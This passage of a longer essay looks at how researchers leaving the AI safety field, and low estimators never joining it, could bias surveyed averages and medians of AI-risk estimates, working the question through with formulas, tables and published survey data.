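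Critics also point out that safety researchers' jobs and status depend on the risk being high. But AI developers have an even larger financial interest in the risk being low, and people who mainly want money or fame have better options than safety research. Because both sides have such motives, we can't tell from them which estimate is wrong.

#### Selection in the comparison groups

The better reply to the critics is that the groups with low estimates were also selected, and forecasters are the usual example. In a tournament that ended in October 2022, superforecasters, people with an exceptional record of predicting events, gave a median probability of 0.38% that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, while AI specialists gave 3.9%. Critics pointed out that 42% of the specialists had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, which could help explain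 the gap.

But a forecaster who becomes convinced that AI is likely to kill everyone may stop forecasting elections and go into AI safety. Suppose that 80 out of 100 forecasters put the risk at 2% and the other 20 put it at 42%. Their average is 10%. If the worried 20 all join the safety field, a survey of forecasters will find 2% and a survey of the newcomers to safety will find 42%. Critics would call the newcomers biased and treat the forecasters as neutral, but the same 20 decisions produced both figures. (The numbers are invented, and nobody has counted how many forecasters have made this move.)

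The reply is much weaker when the comparison is with AI researchers in general, because there are so many of them. If 500 people whose risk estimates averaged 50% left a group of 20,000 whose average was 16%, the group's average would fall by less than one point. Many of those 500 would also stay in the sampling frame, because the 2023 survey went to people who had published in leading AI journals and conferences, where technical safety researchers publish too. A machine learning researcher who becomes alarmed and switches to alignment could still receive it.

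Selection among AI researchers can't explain much of the gap between their 5% and the summit's 25%. Who chooses to enter safety work probably explains a good deal of it, along with differences in question wording, in respondents' knowledge of the arguments, and in when they answered. AI researchers may also be more worried now than in 2023. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, November 2026) reports on a survey in which more than half favoured slowing or stopping frontier AI development. Someone with a p(doom) of 3% could favour that too, so the survey doesn't provide a new risk estimate to compare with the earlier one.

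Nonresponse can bias any of these surveys further. About 17% of the AI researchers invited to a similar survey in 2022 took part, and one critic suspected that people already worried about AI were the most likely to answer and that the missing 83% would have lowered the median. Among safety researchers, nonresponse could instead leave out some of the highest risk estimates. Someone who has lost hope but not yet resigned is still on the mailing list, but may see no point in filling in another questionnaire.

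## How far missing pessimists could move the average

A survey's average omits researchers who have left the field, just as it omits those who delete the questionnaire. The size of the error depends on what share of the whole group is missing and how far the missing researchers' estimates are from everyone else's.

### The share missing and how much they differ

Let f be the fraction of the full group that has left, x the mean estimate of the people who left, and s the mean of those who remain, which is what a survey of the field measures. The mean of the full group, m, is a weighted average of the two:

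m = (1 − f)s + fx = s + f(x − s)

If a fraction f of researchers leave, their mean risk estimate is x, and the mean among those still surveyed is s, then the mean for the whole group is higher than the surveyed mean by f(x − s). Suppose 10 out of 100 researchers leave with an average estimate of 90%, and the other 90 average 30%. A survey of those who remain gives 30%, while the mean for all 100 is 36%. The difference is 0.1 × 60, or six percentage points.

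If the people who leave have the same average estimate as those who stay, x − s is zero and their leaving doesn't change the average, however many go. The effect also has an upper limit, because nobody can put the risk above 100%. If the remaining researchers average 34%, as the leaders at the 2026 summit did, the departure of 5% of the group can have lowered the average by at most 3.3 points.

Survey statisticians use the same reasoning for people who don't reply. The National Research Council's *Nonresponse in Social Science Surveys* (2013) describes the resulting bias as the product of how many people are missing and how much they differ from those who reply, so the response rate alone predicts it poorly. In one of its examples, people who do volunteer work are also more willing to answer surveys, so surveys with low response rates contain too many volunteers. Adjusting for age or sex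 doesn't fix this, because volunteers answer more often within each of those groups too.

Surveys of p(doom) could have a similar problem, since hope may affect both whether someone stays in research and how they answer. Giving more weight to underrepresented employers or age groups wouldn't make up for the missing answers if the least hopeful people in every group had left research.

### The 2021 survey without MIRI

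Bensinger published the individual answers to his 2021 survey without names, so anyone can remove some and recalculate the average. Twenty-seven people said they had done a lot of technical safety research and gave a single figure for each question. Another technical researcher gave only ranges, one from 10% to 90%. Five of the 27 named MIRI as their employer.

| What would make the future drastically worse | Mean, all 27 | Mean without MIRI's five | Median, all 27 | Median without MIRI's five |
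|---|---|---|---|---|
| Too little technical safety research | 36% | 28% | 25% | 20% |
| AI systems not doing what the people deploying them intended | 44% | 36% | 40% | 30% |

On the question about AI systems, the five respondents from MIRI averaged 80% and the other 22 averaged 36%, a gap of 44 points. Leaving out the MIRI respondents lowers the mean by about eight points, which matches the formula's result of 5/27 × 44.

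This is a thought experiment, not a measurement of how MIRI's change of course affected the field. The answers are anonymous, so outsiders can't tell which of the five later gave up technical work, and several MIRI researchers continued it. Not all five gave extreme answers to both questions. One put the danger from too little research at 26%, slightly below the average of the people outside MIRI, partly because alignment might be impossible or the company that built the AI might apply a solution badly. If that person alone had left, the average for that question would have risen slightly.

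Where respondents work is only a rough guide to how pessimistic they are. Only three of the 27 gave answers above 90% on the question about AI systems, and one of them named no employer. Leaving out these three lowers the mean from 44% to 37.5%, so three people can move it by most of the amount that MIRI's respondents do.

The effect is this large partly because MIRI staff were overrepresented among the respondents. They made up 19% of the technical researchers who gave a single figure, but Bensinger had sent the survey to only 17 people at MIRI, and one estimate for 2022 put the whole technical field at about 300 people. If all 17 had been technical researchers with the same average estimate as the five who answered, their leaving would have lowered the mean of a field of 300 by about 2.5 points.

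Removing people from the other end has a similar effect. The five lowest answers to the question about AI systems ranged from 2% to 10%, with a mean of 6%, and without them the overall mean rises from 44% to 53%. If both groups of five are missing, the mean is 44% again and the median is still 40%, so a reader who saw only the mean and median would not notice that ten of the 27 people were missing.

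### Why the median behaves differently

The median is the middle answer when all the answers are put in order, so it depends on how many people are missing from each side, not on how extreme their views are. If the five respondents from MIRI had each answered 45% instead of between 66% and 98%, the mean of all 27 answers would have been 37% instead of 44%. The median would still have been 40%, because all five answers would still have been above it.

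For this reason, statisticians often prefer the median when a few people give extreme answers. But the median can jump because people round their estimates. In the 2021 data, the median person answered 40%, and the five people just below answered 30%. If any two of the people above 40% had left, the median would have dropped to 30%. Another eight could then have left without changing it. Excluding MIRI lowered the median by ten points and the mean by eight.

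At the 2026 summit, the median was the 30th of 59 answers. If five more people had answered, all with estimates well above the median, the median would have moved up by two and a half places, whether they answered 70% or 99.9%. The published summary doesn't list individual answers, so outsiders can't calculate the change in percentage points. It would probably have been small, because the most common answers were between 20% and 29%.

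### How many people would have to leave

The same five newcomers would have a clearer effect on the summit's mean, which would rise from 34% to about 38% if they all answered 90%, or to about 37% if they all answered 70%. Five is an assumption, since nobody knows how many of the people who gave up would otherwise have been at the summit.

The summit survey had only 59 respondents. Five people missing from a group that size is the same share as about 51 missing from the field of technical safety researchers, which numbered roughly 600 in 2025.

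That figure comes from Stephen McAleese, who listed 67 active technical organisations in *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) and estimated that they employed the equivalent of 604 full-time researchers. He looked at staff pages, LinkedIn profiles and publications, then made what he called an intuitive guess for each organisation. His estimate for 2022 was about 300. He fitted a growth rate of 21% a year, which would give about 730 by autumn 2026.

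The true number may be a lot higher. One reader noticed that McAleese had revised his figures for past years upwards and suggested that he was still missing a third to a half of the field, which would put the total between 900 and 1,200. McAleese replied that he had revised the figures partly because he now assumed that each organisation had always been its current size. His list also overcounts in places. It includes 15 people in David Krueger's group at Cambridge, although Krueger now works in Montreal.

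The careers organisation 80,000 Hours also thinks McAleese's count is low. He put the whole field, including policy and campaigning, at 1,100 people. The organisation's *How AI could create the world's biggest problems* gives a higher estimate of a few thousand, because McAleese included only organisations that describe their work as AI safety. Its *AI safety fieldbuilding* reports that nearly 1,000 former students of a single course provider, BlueDot Impact, now have full-time jobs in AI safety. If McAleese's count were right, these former students would make up almost the whole field, which seems unlikely.

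The formula also gives the number of departures needed for an effect of a given size. If N people remain and n have left, then f = n/(N + n), and an effect of d percentage points requires n = Nd/(x − s − d). The table assumes that the researchers who remain average 34%, which is the summit's figure. Technical researchers may well have a different average.

| Researchers remaining | Mean estimate of those who left | Departures for 1 point | For 5 points | For 10 points |
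|---|---|---|---|---|
| 600 | 90% | 11 | 59 | 130 |
| 600 | 70% | 17 | 97 | 231 |
| 1,200 | 90% | 22 | 118 | 261 |
| 1,200 | 70% | 34 | 194 | 462 |

The known cases would have lowered the average by far less than five points. McAleese lists MIRI twice, once as a technical organisation of ten people that closed in 2024 and once as an advocacy organisation of five that began the same year. If all ten had left technical work, and their risk estimates had averaged 80%, as those of MIRI's respondents did in 2021, the mean of a field of 600 would have fallen by about three-quarters of a point. Several of them continued technical work, so the real effect was smaller.

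By Kokotajlo's count, OpenAI's safety staff shrank by about 14 people in 2024. Even if all of them had put the risk at 90% and left research, which they certainly did not, the mean estimate would have fallen by only 1.3 percentage points.

Most researchers who lose hope may leave quietly. Yudkowsky and Soares are the two clearest examples of people with extreme estimates who moved from technical work to campaigning. Suppose that for each of them, another ten left without telling anyone why. If all 22 had estimates of 90%, their absence would lower the field's average by two percentage points. Lowering it by ten points would take about 130 missing people with estimates that high, more than one for every five researchers still working. In a field where so many people know each other, somebody would probably have noticed that many departures.

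Even a larger effect could be hard to see in the surveys. The answers at the summit had a standard deviation of 24 points, so they typically differed from the average by about that much. The means of two random samples of 59 people from a group with this spread would differ by about nine points or more roughly one time in 20 by chance. Exit selection would produce a nine-point gap between two such surveys only if about 115 people with estimates of 90% left a field that still had 600 members afterwards.

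New arrivals make the comparison even harder. At McAleese's growth rate, a field of 604 people gains about 127 in a year. If the newcomers' average estimate were ten points lower than everyone else's, they would reduce the field's mean by 1.7 points, roughly twice the effect of ten people at 90% leaving. According to 80,000 Hours, two organisations that train newcomers estimated that about 2,000 people would complete AI safety research fellowships in 2026. Which of them employers hire probably affects next year's average more than a few well-known resignations do.

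### When the two biases would cancel

To compare exit selection with entry selection, the full group also has to include people who considered the arguments, thought the risk was low and never joined. Let P be the number of missing pessimists and L the number of missing low estimators, whose mean estimate is l. The surveyed mean equals the mean of the full group when

P(x − s) = L(s − l)

The further a missing pessimist's risk estimate is from the surveyed mean, the more including it would move the average. One estimate far above the mean can offset several that are slightly below it.

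With s at 34%, x at 90% and l at 5%, each missing pessimist is 56 points above s and each missing low estimator is 29 points below it, so one missing pessimist offsets about two missing low estimators. All three inputs are assumptions. Only the 34% comes from a recent survey of people in the field, and it reflects the estimates of leaders rather than technical researchers.

The next table keeps s at 34% and varies the other two.

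| Mean estimate of the missing pessimists | Low estimators at 1% | At 5% | At 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.5 | 0.6 | 1.1 |
| 70% | 1.1 | 1.2 | 2.6 |
| 90% | 1.7 | 1.9 | 4.0 |
| 99% | 2.0 | 2.2 | 4.6 |

Each entry is the number of missing low estimators that one missing pessimist would balance. The exact value of l hardly matters when it is below 5%. If the low estimators gave 0.38%, as superforecasters did for extinction by 2100, a pessimist at 90% would still balance 1.7 of them.

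The pessimists' estimates make more difference, but evidence about them is poor. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists Yudkowsky above 95% and Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, above 80%. But these figures come from other lists and are answers to different questions. Paul Christiano appears at 46%, more than twice the 22% he gave for an AI takeover, presumably because the higher figure covers other disasters too. Pessimists who speak publicly may also give more extreme estimates than those who leave quietly. Kokotajlo's estimate was 70%, and a missing pessimist at that level would offset barely more than one person at 5% in the average.

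The estimates should also date from when people left, since some may grow more worried afterwards. The National Research Council notes that surveying the same people repeatedly helps here, because the organisers still have the early answers of those who drop out.

The balance is most sensitive to s, the average estimate of the researchers who remain. If they averaged 23%, as respondents did in 2020, one missing pessimist at 90% would offset 3.7 missing low estimators at 5%. If they averaged 44%, like the technical researchers in the 2021 survey, one missing pessimist would offset only 1.2. So the higher the field's average, the less the absence of pessimists offsets entry selection.

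The larger uncertainty is whom to count as missing. If the full group is everyone who has ever had a job in technical safety research, it excludes people who never joined, and the only missing low estimates are those of researchers who left because they came to think the danger was exaggerated. Twenty researchers who left because they had lost hope would then roughly balance forty of these in the average. Nobody has counted either group, but those two numbers are similar enough that the effects could cancel.

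If the full group includes AI researchers in general, cancellation is much less likely. In the 2023 survey of AI researchers by Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts, the 1,321 people who answered the question about extinction or disempowerment gave a mean estimate of 16.2%. If a survey with a mean of 34% left out just these 1,321 people, it would also have to leave out about 420 pessimists with estimates of 90% for the two absences to cancel. That is more than two-thirds of McAleese's estimate for the entire technical field.

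Counting all 1,321 could be unfair, since many of them may never have thought much about extinction. If only one in five had studied the arguments carefully, and this fifth had the same average as the rest, the number of missing pessimists needed would fall to about 84, which is still far more than anyone has identified. Many AI researchers also did not take part in that survey, and including the well-informed ones would raise the number again.

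The invented group of 1,000 people from the beginning gives a similar result. Six hundred of them put the risk at 2% and never joined the field, and all 50 people who put it at 95% gave up. The survey average was 29%, still well above the whole group's true average of 16%, because the departures offset only about a fifth of the effect of the 600 not joining. About 240 people at 95% would have had to leave to offset all of it.

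Entry selection can move the average more than pessimists' departures can, because it draws on a much larger group. Only people who have joined the field can leave it, and it has perhaps a thousand technical researchers. The people who could have joined but found the arguments unconvincing may number many thousands. Would-be recruits who despair before they start, like the student who became a nurse, would help offset this difference, but only if there were hundreds of them.

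Missing high and low estimates also cancel under different conditions for the mean and the median. The median stays right if equal numbers of people are missing from above and below it, whatever their estimates. Suppose a survey is missing ten pessimists who estimate 90% and about twenty people who estimate 5%. Its mean will be right, but its median will be a little too high. If ten of each are missing, the median will be right and the mean slightly too low.

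### A balanced average can still be wrong

Even if the two biases cancelled exactly, the survey would only measure the full group's average belief, which could still be wrong. A representative survey of physicists in 1890 would probably have put the Sun's age at tens of millions of years, rather than about 4.6 billion, because nobody knew about nuclear fusion.

Averaging many estimates removes errors only when different people make different mistakes. Suppose everyone's estimate is the truth plus a personal error of about 24 points in either direction and a shared error of 20 points, because they have all read the same few arguments. In a survey of 600 people, the personal errors will almost cancel, leaving about one point, but the shared error will still be 20 points. AI safety researchers do read many of the same arguments, and they have no record of past superintelligences to check those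 arguments against.

Errors in individual estimates may also be large. Many of the people who answered Bensinger said their figures were uncertain or unstable. One technical researcher wrote that a few more hours of thought, or a different mood, could easily change the answer by tens of percentage points. That is several times the effect of removing everyone at MIRI from the average.

Even if missing pessimists and missing optimists offset each other in the average, their absence would hide how much researchers disagree. Removing the five MIRI respondents and the five people who gave the lowest estimates from the 2021 survey hardly changes the mean or median, but it narrows the range of answers from 2–98% to 15–92%. Only one of the 17 remaining answers is above 80%, and the nearly one-fifth of respondents who put the risk at 10% or less are gone.
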